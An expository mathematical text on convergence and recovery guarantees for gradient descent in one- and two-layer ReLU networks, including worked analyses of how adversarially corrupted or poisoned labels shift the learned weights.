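# Guarantees for training shallow neural networks by gradient descent, and why they are hard to extend to adversarially corrupted labels

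## What a training guarantee promises and how labels can be corrupted

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs match the labels on a set of examples, such as photographs labelled with the name of what they show. In practice this usually works. For some small or very wide networks, mathematicians can also prove that it works, but most of those proofs assume that the labels are correct, or at least that their errors average out. Real labels often violate that assumption. Annotators make systematic mistakes, and an attacker can insert wrong labels into the training data to make the model fail, which is a form of data poisoning. How much of a proof still holds when labels are corrupted depends on what the theorem claimed and how much freedom the person corrupting the labels has.

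### Networks, losses and training algorithms

A shallow, or two-layer, network has one hidden layer. It computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + a_kσ(w_k·x).

The input x is a list of d numbers. Each of the k hidden units, or neurons, computes the weighted sum w_j·x and applies a fixed function σ, called the activation. The output is the sum of the results, weighted by a_j. The most common activation is the ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The leaky ReLU, σ(z) = max(αz, z) with 0 < α ≤ 1, has slope α for negative z. The smallest network is a single neuron, σ(w·x). Many proofs assume that training changes only the inner weights w_j. In *Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width*, for example, Frei, Cao and Gu (2021) set each a_j at random to +a or −a and then keep it fixed.

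A loss function measures the disagreement between the network's output f(x) and the label y. For real-valued labels, it is usually the squared loss, (f(x) − y)². For two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, the network predicts the sign of f(x), and the loss is usually the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), also known as cross-entropy. A prediction with the wrong sign has a logistic loss of at least log 2, about 0.69, so a network whose average logistic loss is 0.069 gets at most one example in ten wrong.

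Gradient descent computes the slope of the average loss L with respect to every weight and takes a small step downhill: w ← w − s·∇L(w), where s is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope from one or a few examples at each step. It has two versions, which behave quite differently when labels are wrong. Online SGD, the version that Frei and colleagues analyse, draws fresh samples and uses each only once, so on average each step goes downhill on the expected loss over the whole data distribution. The other version passes repeatedly over a fixed training set of n examples. A wrong label then pushes the weights in the same direction on every pass, and a big enough network can end up memorising it.

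None of this is guaranteed automatically, because the loss is not convex in the weights. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so every downhill path leads to the bottom. Take a single ReLU neuron with one weight w and one training example, x = 1 with label 1. The loss is (1 − max(0, w))². For every negative w it equals 1 and its slope is zero, so gradient descent that starts at w = −1 never moves, although w = 1 fits perfectly. The leaky ReLU avoids this problem, but networks with several neurons have another. The sum σ(w₁x) + σ(w₂x) equals |x| when (w₁, w₂) is either (1, −1) or (−1, 1), but at the midpoint, (0, 0), the network always outputs zero. If the loss were convex, the midpoint between two perfect fits would also be a perfect fit.

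Training can also get stuck outside toy cases, even under conditions that look ideal. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied networks that add up k ReLU neurons, with Gaussian inputs, squared loss, and labels generated by a network of the same form with perpendicular weight vectors. Their computer-assisted proof shows that for k between 6 and 20 the loss can still have spurious local minima, points where every small step increases the loss but a better solution exists elsewhere. In their experiments, training often ended at one of these minima, and more often as the network grew. Networks with slightly more neurons than the one generating the labels did much better. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) partly explains this by showing that, for several symmetric families of such minima, adding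 one or two neurons turns the minimum into a saddle, a point from which a small step can reduce the loss. Whether gradient descent succeeds therefore depends on the width, the starting point and the data, and has to be proved case by case.

### Three kinds of guarantee

A *convergence guarantee* is a proof that training drives the training loss to its minimum, or to some stated value, usually with a bound on the number of steps. Theorists are still extending these guarantees. *Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures* (2025) claims that, for a broad class of networks, gradient flow (the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps) almost always shrinks the training loss exponentially fast. Such a guarantee applies only to the examples in the training set.

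A *recovery guarantee* is stronger and requires realizable labels, meaning that they are the outputs of a fixed network called the teacher. It guarantees that the weights of the student, the network being trained, come close to the teacher's weights. Some ambiguity always remains, because renumbering the neurons, or doubling w_j and halving a_j, does not change what a ReLU network computes. Recovery theorems either allow for such changes or rule them out by convention, for instance by fixing the outer weights.

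A *generalization guarantee* bounds the error on new data from the same distribution. Recovery usually implies generalization. For a single ReLU neuron, the outputs on an input x under weights w and w* differ by at most ‖w − w*‖·‖x‖, so close weights give close predictions on inputs of moderate length. The converse doesn't hold, because a student network with more neurons than its teacher can predict perfectly without recovering the teacher's weights.

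A network can easily converge in training without generalizing. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a network with a single hidden layer of 512 neurons on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. With the true labels and no extra regularization, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 50.51% on the test images. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained again. The network still reached 99.34% on the training set, but only 10.61% on the test set, about what guessing gives with ten classes.

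Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n distinct inputs in d dimensions. One can build such a network by projecting the inputs onto a direction that gives each a different position, ordering them by position, and giving each neuron an offset so that it switches on just before one of them. The first neuron's outer weight then sets the output on the first input, the second neuron corrects the output on the second without changing the first, and so on. The construction works equally well for true and meaningless labels, so a theorem that guarantees good predictions on new data has to use some property of the labels, and an adversary will target that property.

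### From random errors to an adversary

Let f* be the function that gives the correct labels, and let y be the label that the learning algorithm receives. Theorists have several formal models of how y can differ from the correct label, ranging roughly from harmless to hostile. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) draw the main distinction between benign noise, where one random process affects all examples alike, and adversarial noise, where an opponent may treat each example differently.

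**Zero-mean noise.** Each real-valued label is y = f*(x) + ξ, where ξ is random and averages to zero at every input. No adversary chooses the errors, which may be large as long as their variance is finite. The expected squared loss splits into E(f(x) − f*(x))² + E ξ², because the cross term, −2·E[(f(x) − f*(x))·ξ], vanishes when ξ has mean zero at every x. The second term doesn't depend on the weights, so the noise doesn't change which weights are best, and the learner only needs more data. If the errors can depend on x in a systematic way, the cross term need not vanish.

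**Random flips at a fixed rate.** The analogue for two classes is random classification noise, in which every label flips independently with the same probability η, below one half. Again, no adversary chooses which labels to corrupt. The average label at x becomes (1 − 2η)·f*(x), which shrinks the true label by a known factor but keeps its sign. With 10% flips, for example, a true label of +1 averages +0.8. According to Blanc and colleagues, many efficient learning algorithms can be adapted to reach high accuracy at any flip rate bounded away from one half.

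Under **Massart noise**, each input x has its own unknown probability η(x) of having its label flipped, and η(x) never exceeds a bound η below one half. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gives an equivalent description in which the label is correct with probability 1 − η and chosen by an adversary with probability η. The adversary may know the input and the true function but cannot choose which examples it controls. If you could draw the label of the same input many times, the majority label would still be correct.

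Massart noise is harder to handle than random flips. Diakonikolas and colleagues studied halfspaces, classifiers of the form sign(w·x) that divide the input space in two along a flat boundary. Suppose every input lies some distance from the true boundary. Under random flips, minimising a suitable convex loss then finds a good halfspace. Under Massart noise, they prove that no convex loss, minimised over the whole input space, is guaranteed to do noticeably better than random guessing. They explain that the expected effect of the noise on each label is known in advance under random flips but not under Massart noise. Their efficient algorithm, which achieves error η + ε for any small ε > 0, instead solves a sequence of convex problems on different parts of the space and combines the answers.

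Under **bounded additive corruption**, an adversary shifts a real-valued label instead of flipping it. *Guarantees on Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks Under a Data Poisoning Attack* (Karmakar, Mukherjee and Muthukumar, 2020) uses a model in which the algorithm asks for the label of x and, with probability β(x), the adversary is allowed to interfere. The algorithm then receives f*(x) + ξ, with |ξ| ≤ θ, instead of the true label f*(x). The adversary chooses ξ knowing the true network and all the data so far, and is limited only by θ and β(x). If β(x) = 1 everywhere, every label may be wrong. This model is hard to rank against the flip models because it permits far more errors than Massart noise does, but each error is small.

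**Adversarial label noise.** The adversary chooses where the errors go, subject only to a limit on their total amount. In classification, the limit is a fraction η of the probability mass. In regression, it is typically a bound on the average squared error, which allows a few very large shifts. The adversary may flip labels with probability 1 in some places. If η is 5%, for example, they can reverse every label in a region that holds 5% of the inputs. A learner then cannot recover the true labels from any amount of data in that region, because the labels there are consistently wrong. The adversary may know the true function, the input distribution and the learning algorithm, but in the standard version they must commit to their changes before the training examples are drawn.

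**An adversary who sees the training set.** The strongest adversary who can change only labels sees all n training examples before choosing which m labels to change. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) introduced this kind of adversary but also allowed it to replace inputs; the label-only version is called nasty classification noise. Seeing the sample lets the adversary target regions with few examples. If only three training examples fall in a remote region of the input space, changing their labels is enough to control what the network learns there. An adversary who had to commit before seeing the sample couldn't have known which region would have so few examples.

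*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves that an adversary gains little from seeing the data before corrupting it, provided that data are plentiful. Any algorithm that works on n examples against an adversary who commits beforehand can also be used against one who sees the data. This requires collecting a much larger sample, on the order of n⁴ in the paper's bound for two-class labels, and running the algorithm on n examples drawn at random after the adversary has corrupted it. The two situations are then nearly indistinguishable, because the adversary can't predict which examples will be drawn. The theorem covers this subsampling procedure, but ordinary gradient descent on a fixed training set uses all the data, so the equivalence doesn't automatically carry over to it. Results that allow an adversary to pick m of n labels therefore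 need their own argument.

### Attacks on inputs

In all of these models the inputs are unchanged, unlike in two better-known threats. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the stage of a system's life at which they happen. Much of the popular discussion concerns attacks after training, when someone alters an input to fool a finished model. In an example from NIST, stray markings on a road mislead a driverless car and could send it into oncoming traffic. The training data and labels may have been perfect in such a case. Proofs about these attacks bound a different quantity, the worst loss over all small changes to a test input.

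The other threat arises during training and affects inputs as well as labels. Under malicious noise, the adversary gains control of each example independently with probability η and may then replace its input, label or both. Under nasty noise, the adversary sees all the examples before choosing which to replace. Control over inputs matters here because many proofs assume that the inputs follow a convenient distribution, often a Gaussian. An adversary who changes only labels can't violate that assumption, but one who controls inputs can, by concentrating examples in one spot or placing a few so far out that they dominate the gradient.

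### What to aim for when labels are wrong

When a teacher network supplies correct labels, some set of weights has zero error, which gives training a clear target. With corrupted labels there may be no such weights, so the standard approach is to compare the trained network's error with OPT, the smallest error that any member of a reference class achieves on the same corrupted data. For halfspaces, OPT is the minimum over w of the probability that sign(w·x) differs from y; for a ReLU neuron under squared loss, it is the minimum over w of E(σ(w·x) − y)². *Agnostic learning* is learning judged against OPT, with no assumption about how the labels came about. It is the same problem as learning under adversarial label noise. If an adversary flips a fraction η of the labels of some halfspace, that halfspace has error η on the corrupted data, so OPT is at most η.

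Ideally, the error would be at most OPT + ε for any small ε, but for many classes this can't be achieved in reasonable time. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Learning of Multi-index Models via Iterative Subspace Approximation* that even for halfspaces with Gaussian inputs, known hardness results imply a running time in which the exponent of the dimension d grows as ε shrinks. Theorists therefore settle for a constant-factor guarantee, an error of at most C·OPT + ε, where C depends on neither d nor ε. Weaker results guarantee only an error on the order of √OPT, which is considerably worse when noise is rare. At OPT = 1%, a factor of 3 gives an error of 3%, while the square root gives 10% before any constants.

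One can also measure the trained classifier's error against the truth f* instead of the corrupted labels. If the classifier disagrees with the labels on a fraction OPT + ε of the data, and the labels disagree with f* on a fraction η, then the classifier disagrees with f* on at most OPT + η + ε, hence at most 2η + ε. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, stresses that the two ways of measuring error lead to different answers about what is achievable. An example shows why, and also why exact recovery stops making sense. Suppose two candidate functions differ on a region that holds 10% of the inputs, and the adversary may corrupt 5%. The adversary replaces each label in that region with a fair coin toss. On average, half of the tosses match the true label, so this corrupts 5% of all labels. The data look the same whichever function is true, and both functions have an error of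 5% on them. No algorithm can determine which function to recover, even with unlimited time and data, and its output will differ from at least one of them on at least 5% of inputs. If the region is a single very common input, a classifier that must give one fixed answer there could be wrong on the full 10%.

Karmakar and colleagues show that bounded additive corruption can make it impossible to recover the true weights exactly. In their example, a single ReLU neuron has true weights w* and inputs of length at most r. The adversary picks other weights w′ within distance θ/r of w* and adds σ(w′·x) − σ(w*·x) to every label, which shifts no label by more than θ. The labels are then exactly what a neuron with weights w′ would produce without noise, so an algorithm guaranteed to recover the weights exactly from clean data will return w′. OPT is zero on this data even though every label may be wrong,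 because OPT measures how well the class fits the labels the learner sees. With r = 10 and θ = 0.5, the adversary can move the answer by 0.05 in any direction. A recovery theorem for corrupted labels can therefore guarantee at best that the weights end up within some radius of w*, and that radius has to grow with θ.

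## One neuron with correct labels, and how a small attack moves the answer

A single ReLU neuron is small enough that one can follow the effect of a wrong label through the whole proof. The teacher is a neuron with weights w*, so the labels are y = σ(w*·x), and the student is a second neuron, σ(w·x). The expected squared loss is

F(w) = ½·E[(σ(w·x) − σ(w*·x))²],

where the factor ½ only tidies up the derivative. With correct labels, F(w*) = 0, so a recovery guarantee has to show that training ends at w*. From here on, w* has length 1 unless stated otherwise.

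### Starting at zero

In *Learning ReLUs via Gradient Descent*, Soltanolkotabi (2017) proved such a guarantee for inputs whose coordinates are independent standard Gaussians. Training starts at w = 0 and uses the same n examples at every step. With a failure probability that shrinks exponentially in n, the distance from w to w* after t steps is at most (½)^t·‖w*‖, so ten steps reduce it to less than 0.1% of its initial value.

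The number of examples, n, only has to exceed a constant times n₀, which measures how much freedom remains in w* given what you already know about it. With no prior knowledge, n₀ is about d. If you know that most of the weights are zero, n₀ can be far smaller, so n can be smaller than d. After each step, the algorithm moves w to the nearest point that fits the prior knowledge. The theorem sets this constraint using the true w*, so in practice you would have to guess the constraint.

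Zero looks like an odd place to start, because the ReLU has a kink there: its slope is 0 on the left and 1 on the right. Soltanolkotabi's convention gives the kink a positive slope, so every example counts in the first step, which leads (before the constraint comes in) to

w₁ = (2/n)·(y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y_n x_n).

For Gaussian inputs, the expected value of this sum is exactly w*. The label depends only on z, the component of x along w*, so the other directions average to zero. Along w*, the average of σ(z)·z is ½, half the variance of z, and the factor 2 turns that into 1. Soltanolkotabi shows that the distance from w₁ to w* is at most 3.5% of ‖w*‖, and the rest of the proof takes place within that neighbourhood.

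So the labels have most of their effect in one step, as the weights in an average. Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods*, point out that this is a special case. With enough data, the first step alone gets arbitrarily close to w*, but only if training starts from exactly zero and uses that convention about the kink. If the slope at zero were 0, the neuron would never move.

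### Starting at random

Yehudai and Shamir wanted a guarantee for the random starting points that people actually use. Their method is to ask whether a small step downhill brings w closer to w*. After a step of size s, the squared distance is

‖w − w*‖² − 2s·∇F(w)·(w − w*) + s²·‖∇F(w)‖².

For small s the last term hardly matters, so the distance shrinks whenever the inner product ∇F(w)·(w − w*) is positive. For the ReLU, the gradient is

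∇F(w) = E[(σ(w·x) − σ(w*·x))·1{w·x > 0}·x],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The indicator is the slope of the ReLU: an input that leaves the neuron off has no influence on its weights. Taking the inner product with w − w* gives

∇F(w)·(w − w*) = E[(σ(w·x) − σ(w*·x))·1{w·x > 0}·(w·x − w*·x)].

An input with w·x ≤ 0 contributes nothing. If w·x and w*·x are both positive, both ReLUs pass their numbers through unchanged, and the contribution is ((w − w*)·x)². If w·x is positive and w*·x is not, the contribution is w·x times (w·x − w*·x), a product of two positive numbers. Throwing away these last inputs can only lower the total, hence

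∇F(w)·(w − w*) ≥ E[1{w·x > 0, w*·x > 0}·((w − w*)·x)²].

The right-hand side is what linear regression would give on the inputs that switch on both neurons. It is useful only if there are enough such inputs and they don't all lie along one line. Yehudai and Shamir therefore assume that the inputs are spread out, meaning that their projection onto the plane through w and w* has density at least β everywhere within distance α of the origin. For weights of length at most 2, the inner product is then at least ‖w − w*‖² times a positive constant that depends on the angle between w and w*.

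For standard Gaussian inputs one can work the constant out directly. If φ is the angle in radians, it is

μ(φ) = (π − φ − sin φ)/(2π).

This is 0.5 when w points the same way as w*, 0.09 when the angle between them is 90°, 0.012 at 135° and 0.00014 at 170°. The inputs that activate both neurons form a wedge that narrows as w turns away from w*.

When w points exactly opposite to w*, no input switches on both neurons, so the inequality gives no information. The gradient is still nonzero there. For Gaussian inputs it equals w/2, so training moves w straight towards the origin. Gradient flow converges to the origin, where the neuron outputs zero for every input. Under the spread assumption, Yehudai and Shamir show that the origin is the only place other than w* where training with weights of length at most 2 can stall. The angle is also hard to control near the origin, because a small step can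 turn a tiny w in almost any direction.

One of their theorems avoids both problems by starting w within distance 1 of w*. The origin lies outside that ball, every point inside makes an angle of less than 90° with w*, and each step shrinks the distance, so w stays in the ball. A small random start lands in the ball about half the time, roughly whenever it points to the same side as w*. If each starting weight is Gaussian with standard deviation τ ≤ 1/(d√2), the probability of landing there is at least ½ − τd/4 − 1.2^(−d). From such a start, and for inputs of bounded length, the squared distance to w* under gradient flow falls at least as fast as e^(−λt), with λ = α⁴β/210 for the ReLU. Gradient descent with a small fixed step also converges exponentially fast. Online SGD is slower, because the step size in the theorem has to shrink with the square of the target accuracy.

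These rates are pessimistic. For a Gaussian, the best choice of α makes λ about 0.0016, about fifty times smaller than the 0.09 from the direct calculation.

A one-in-two chance of success is a weak guarantee, although one can restart. Yehudai and Shamir prove success with probability close to 1 for the ReLU when the input distribution is also spherically symmetric, meaning that rotations don't change it. Under gradient flow, the angle between w and w* then never grows, and w can shrink to zero only if it points almost exactly away from w*. In high dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to w*, so the chance of a bad start is exponentially small in d.

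The angle does not always shrink under other input distributions. In a two-dimensional experiment with the centre of the Gaussian inputs moved to (0, 1) and w* = (1, 0), gradient descent was run from three starting points. The angle grew at first, so the proof does not apply to these inputs, but all three runs still reached w*.

### Correct labels can still fail

Without assumptions on the inputs, gradient descent can fail on perfectly labelled data. Yehudai and Shamir construct an example with d possible inputs, one along each coordinate axis, in either the positive or the negative direction. The i-th weight affects only the neuron's output on the i-th input. If the weight's starting sign leaves the neuron off on that input, the weight never changes, as in the one-weight example from the previous section.

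Whoever picks the inputs knows how the learner draws its starting weights, and gives each input the sign that is less likely to activate the neuron. With probability exponentially close to 1, at least a quarter of the weights never change. The loss then stays at least 1/(8d) above its minimum. For comparison, a neuron that always outputs zero has a loss of 1/(2d). Running more steps or using SGD instead of gradient descent doesn't help.

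Training can also fail because of the activation. Yehudai and Shamir use an earlier theorem by Shamir to argue that for periodic activations, even with Gaussian inputs, the gradient at any given w is almost the same whichever w* generated the labels. The differences shrink exponentially with the dimension, so a tiny numerical error would hide them. Pillaud-Vivien and Schertzer (2025), in *Joint Learning in the Gaussian Single Index Model*, describe a different failure for a neuron whose weight vector always has length 1. Take σ(z) proportional to z³ − 3z and let m = w·w*, which is 1 at the target. With Gaussian inputs, gradient flow increases m at a rate proportional to m²(1 − m²), so a start with m > 0 ends at the target. If m starts below zero, as it does for half of all random starts, it rises towards zero and stalls there, with w perpendicular to w*.

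Both of these activations rise in some places and fall in others. The analysis is much easier if the activation's slope is at least some γ > 0 everywhere, as it is for the leaky ReLU, where γ is the α in its formula. Every input x then contributes at least γ²·((w − w*)·x)² to the inner product, so the argument doesn't need the wedge. Yehudai and Shamir show that gradient descent with a small enough step then converges exponentially fast from any starting point, as long as the inputs aren't too large and vary in every direction.

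Despite these failures, a single ReLU neuron is not inherently hard to learn. Yehudai and Shamir note that an older algorithm, Isotron, learns one with minimal assumptions, and the Neuro-Tron algorithm of Karmakar and colleagues avoids the problem of silent inputs by leaving the indicator out of the update.

### What corruption adds to the gradient

Now let the labels be y = σ(w*·x) + ξ(x), where ξ(x) is the error at input x. Putting these labels into the squared loss changes the gradient to

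∇F(w) − E[ξ(x)·1{w·x > 0}·x].

The first part is the gradient for correct labels, which pulls w towards w* as before. The errors affect the gradient only through the second part, which measures how strongly they are correlated with the inputs that activate the neuron.

If ξ is random noise with mean zero, independent of x, the expectation factors into E[ξ] times E[1{w·x > 0}·x]. Since E[ξ] = 0, the extra term is zero at every w, which is why Yehudai and Shamir can allow zero-mean label noise with almost no added difficulty. On a finite sample the term isn't exactly zero, but it averages toward zero as the sample grows. If the noise has standard deviation θ, the learned weights differ from w* by about θ·√(2d/n) when n is much larger than d. With d = 100 and θ = 0.1, this error is about 0.014 for 10,000 examples and 0.0014 for a million.

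An adversary can choose ξ(x) after looking at x, so the expectation no longer factors. What remains is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Write ρ = √E[ξ(x)²] for the typical size of the errors. In any direction u of length 1,

|E[ξ(x)·1{w·x > 0}·(u·x)]| ≤ ρ·√E[1{w·x > 0}·(u·x)²],

and for standard Gaussian inputs the second square root is √½, about 0.71. Combined with the inequality for correct labels, the corrupted gradient satisfies

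corrupted gradient·(w − w*) ≥ μ(φ)·‖w − w*‖² − 0.71ρ·‖w − w*‖.

The squared term is larger far from w*, so training makes progress there. The other term shrinks only in proportion to the distance, so it can exceed the squared term close to w*. The two are equal at ‖w − w*‖ = 0.71ρ/μ(φ).

Suppose ρ = 0.1 and w starts within distance 1 of w*. The angle is then below 90°, so μ is at least 0.09 and w is guaranteed to get within about 0.78 of w*. At that distance the angle is at most 51°, where μ is larger, so w is guaranteed to get closer still. Repeating the argument brings the guaranteed distance down to about 0.16, but no further. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of examples, so collecting more of them doesn't improve the bound.

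The inequality also shows that smaller label errors can disrupt training when w starts in a bad direction. Suppose that w is tiny and makes an angle of 170° with w*. The clean inner product is then only about 0.0006, so errors with ρ = 0.0008 could cancel it. If the angle were 90°, the adversary would need ρ = 0.35.

Algorithms that tolerate arbitrary label noise still face the same obstacle. In *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness*, Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2023) attribute their final error (a constant times OPT, plus ε) to the difference between the objectives with correct and corrupted labels. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026), which treats data from several groups, likewise bounds the squared distance to w* by C·OPT + ε.

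### A small attack that more data does not cure

Cauchy–Schwarz gives only an upper bound, so real attacks could fall well short of it. The following first-order calculation is this text's own and ignores terms of order θ² in the weights.

Let the inputs be standard Gaussian and let u be a direction of length 1 perpendicular to w*. You can think of w* as reading only the first coordinate of x and of u as the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with the true label. The adversary sets

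ξ(x) = θ·sign(u·x).

It adds θ to the label when the irrelevant coordinate is positive and subtracts θ when it is negative. The calculation takes two steps.

1. At w = w*, the corruption term has size θ·E[1{w*·x > 0}·|u·x|] in the direction u. The two coordinates are independent, half the inputs switch the neuron on, and the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian is √(2/π), so this equals θ·½·√(2/π). In every other direction the term is zero by symmetry.
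2. Near w*, the neuron behaves like a linear function on the half of the inputs that switch it on, so the clean gradient at w* + h is about h/2. The corrupted gradient vanishes where h/2 equals the corruption term, which gives h = √(2/π)·θ·u.

The stationary point therefore moves by about 0.80θ along u. With θ = 0.1, training gives the irrelevant coordinate a weight of about 0.08. Solving without the approximation, using the closed formula for the Gaussian gradient that Yehudai and Shamir quote, gives 0.082.

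If coin tosses instead decided whether each error was +θ or −θ, the errors would not move the stationary point. The histogram of errors would look the same, because in both cases half the labels are too high by θ and half are too low by θ. The adversary moves the stationary point only by matching the signs to the inputs.

Minimizing the error on the corrupted data would not lead back to the true weights w* either, even with a larger sample, because the shifted weights fit the labels better. The mean squared error is θ² at w* and about (1 − 1/π)·θ² at the shifted weights, or 0.01 and roughly 0.0068 for θ = 0.1.

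If no label may move by more than θ, the adversary can do no better than a first-order shift of 0.80θ in any direction, because the corruption term is largest when every error has the same sign as u·x. If only the root-mean-square size ρ of the errors is limited, the adversary can reach a shift of √2·ρ, about 1.41ρ, by adding √2·ρ·(u·x) to the label wherever w*·x > 0. For ρ = 0.1 that is 0.14, not far below the guaranteed distance of 0.16, so the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is nearly tight here.

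The attack of Karmakar and colleagues from the previous section, which relabels the data with a slightly different neuron, is much weaker by this measure. It moves the weights by θ/r when inputs have length up to r. A Gaussian input in 100 dimensions has length about 10, so θ = 0.1 shifts the weights by only about 0.01. However, the different neuron fits the corrupted labels exactly, so there is no remaining error to arouse suspicion.

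The adversary can cause the 0.80θ shift because the squared loss averages errors, so any pattern in them moves the fit. The ReLU's non-convex loss makes it hard to prove that training converges, but it is not the cause of the shift. If the slope on the negative side is 1, the neuron is linear and training is ordinary least squares with a convex loss, yet the shift is exactly √(2/π)·θ, or about 0.80θ. For a leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 on the negative side, the same calculation gives a slightly larger shift, 0.87θ.

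### One label in a thousand

So far every error has been small. An adversary could instead change only one of 1,000 labels, but by any amount. In Soltanolkotabi's first step, changing one label by M moves w₁ by 2M·‖x‖/n. In 100 dimensions ‖x‖ is about 10, so with n = 1,000 the shift is about 0.02·M. Correct labels here rarely exceed 3. A label that is too large by 50 moves w₁ by about 1, which is the distance from the origin to w*, and one that is too large by 5,000 moves it by about 100.

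The proof fails long before that. It requires w₁ to be within 3.5% of w*, and one label that is off by 2 already causes a shift of 4%. The sign attack with θ = 0.1 also breaks the proof, with a shift of 16%, because at w = 0 every example contributes, not just half of them. Later steps don't correct the error from a label that is far too large. The bad example affects every pass over the data, and the weights settle at a distance from w* of the same order as the initial shift.

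Very negative labels do less lasting harm to a ReLU neuron than very high ones. The bad example pushes w away only until w·x ≤ 0, where the neuron outputs zero and the example's gradient vanishes. This cutoff doesn't apply when the label is far too high, because the update then increases w·x and keeps the neuron active.

Capping the fraction of wrong labels therefore gives no protection in regression, because corrupting 0.1% of them can be enough to put the weights anywhere along some direction. Capping the mean squared error limits the damage from one label. With ρ = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, the adversary can move a single label by 0.1·√1000, about 3.2, which shifts the first step by 0.06. With 100,000 examples, it can move that label by 32, but the shift falls to 0.006. Spreading the same total squared error over all the labels can still move the final weights by up to 0.14, regardless of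 the number of examples.

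## Recovering the weights of a two-layer teacher network

With several hidden neurons, the student has k weight vectors to find, and the labels reveal only the sum of the neurons' outputs. The teacher is now

y = v₁\*σ(w₁\*·x) + … + v_k\*σ(w_k\*·x),

and the student has the same form. This causes two difficulties that a single neuron doesn't have.

One obstacle is permutation symmetry. If the output weights are all equal, renumbering the neurons gives a student with six neurons 6! = 720 perfect solutions, and one with 20 neurons about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Halfway between two solutions that differ by swapping two neurons, both of those neurons have weights (w₁\* + w₂\*)/2. They then receive identical gradients, so gradient descent can't separate them. Because there are so many equally good solutions, the single-neuron argument that each step brings w closer to one target can't work everywhere.

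The other difficulty is spurious local minima, which Safran and Shamir found even with correct labels. A recovery proof therefore has to rely on a good initialization, restrict the teacher, or change the loss.

### Computing a good start from moments

In *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2017) compute a starting point close to one of the perfect solutions and then run gradient descent. They assume standard Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels, and at most as many neurons as input dimensions. The teacher's weight vectors must also be linearly independent, and the bounds get worse as the vectors become more alike, as measured by two condition numbers. If s₁ ≥ … ≥ s_k are the singular values of the matrix of weight vectors (the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions), then κ = s₁/s_k and λ = s₁s₂⋯s_k/s_k^k. Both equal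 1 for perpendicular vectors of equal length and about 11.4 for two unit vectors 10° apart. In the worst case, λ grows exponentially with k.

The starting point comes from moments, averages of the label times a polynomial in the input. Take ReLU neurons with weight vectors of length 1, and let u be any direction of length 1. Then

E[y·((u·x)² − 1)] = 0.40·Σ v_i\*(w_i\*·u)².

This is zero when u is perpendicular to all the teacher's weight vectors, so the second-degree moments reveal the k-dimensional subspace that contains them. They don't always reveal the vectors themselves. If w₁\* and w₂\* are perpendicular and v₁\* = v₂\* = 1, then (w₁\*·u)² + (w₂\*·u)² equals 1 for every u in their plane. Higher powers remove the ambiguity. Third-degree moments vanish for the ReLU, but the fourth-degree ones give

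E[y·((u·x)⁴ − 6(u·x)² + 3)] = −0.40·Σ v_i\*(w_i\*·u)⁴.

In the example with two perpendicular vectors, the sum is 1 when u points along w₁\* or w₂\* and only ½ halfway between them.

The algorithm collects such averages in tables with two or more indices, called tensors, and splits the data into three parts.

1. From one part it estimates the matrix of second-degree moments and extracts the k-dimensional subspace.
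2. From another it estimates a three-index tensor inside that subspace and decomposes it into k components, each of which gives the direction of one weight vector up to sign. (For the ReLU, this tensor comes from the fourth-degree moments, with one index contracted against a random vector.)
3. From the last part it works out the lengths and signs.

Restricting the tensor to the subspace shrinks it from a million entries to 125 when d = 100 and k = 5. The number of examples needed for initialization therefore grows only about linearly with d, times a polynomial in k and κ. It also grows as 1/ε², where ε is the target error, so halving the error takes four times as much data. Zhong and colleagues therefore use moments only for a rough estimate, then refine it with gradient descent.

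### Gradient descent near the teacher

Near the teacher, the squared loss is shaped like a bowl. If each w_i\* changes by a small h_i, the loss rises to second order by

½·E[(Σ v_i\*σ′(w_i\*·x)(h_i·x))²],

where σ′ is the slope of the activation. For ReLU neurons, this can't be zero unless every h_i is. As x crosses the boundary where neuron i switches on, the sum inside the brackets jumps by v_i\*·(h_i·x). If the sum is always zero, h_i·x must therefore be zero all along that boundary, which means that h_i is a multiple of w_i\*. A change that only lengthens or shortens linearly independent weight vectors still changes the output. Linear neurons fail this test, since their total output depends only on the sum of the v_i\*w_i\*.

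Zhong and colleagues prove that the loss is locally strongly convex, meaning that it has positive curvature in every direction within some distance of the teacher's weights. They require the activation to be sufficiently nonlinear and either smooth or piecewise linear, with a slope that is never negative and grows no faster than a power of the input. The ReLU, leaky ReLU, squared ReLU, sigmoid and tanh all qualify. The radius of the convex region shrinks polynomially as k and λ grow.

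If the curvature there lies between m and M, gradient descent with step size 1/M multiplies the squared distance to the teacher by at most 1 − m/M per step. The lower bound m is proportional to 1/(κ²λ), so training is slow when the teacher's neurons are similar. Each step in the theorem uses a fresh batch of examples because the curvature estimate requires data independent of the current weights. The total number of examples grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε².

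This last part of the proof needs a smooth activation, so the complete theorem covers the squared ReLU, max(0, z)², but not the ordinary ReLU. For the ReLU, they prove that the initial weights are accurate and that the loss is convex near the teacher's weights, but not that gradient descent converges.

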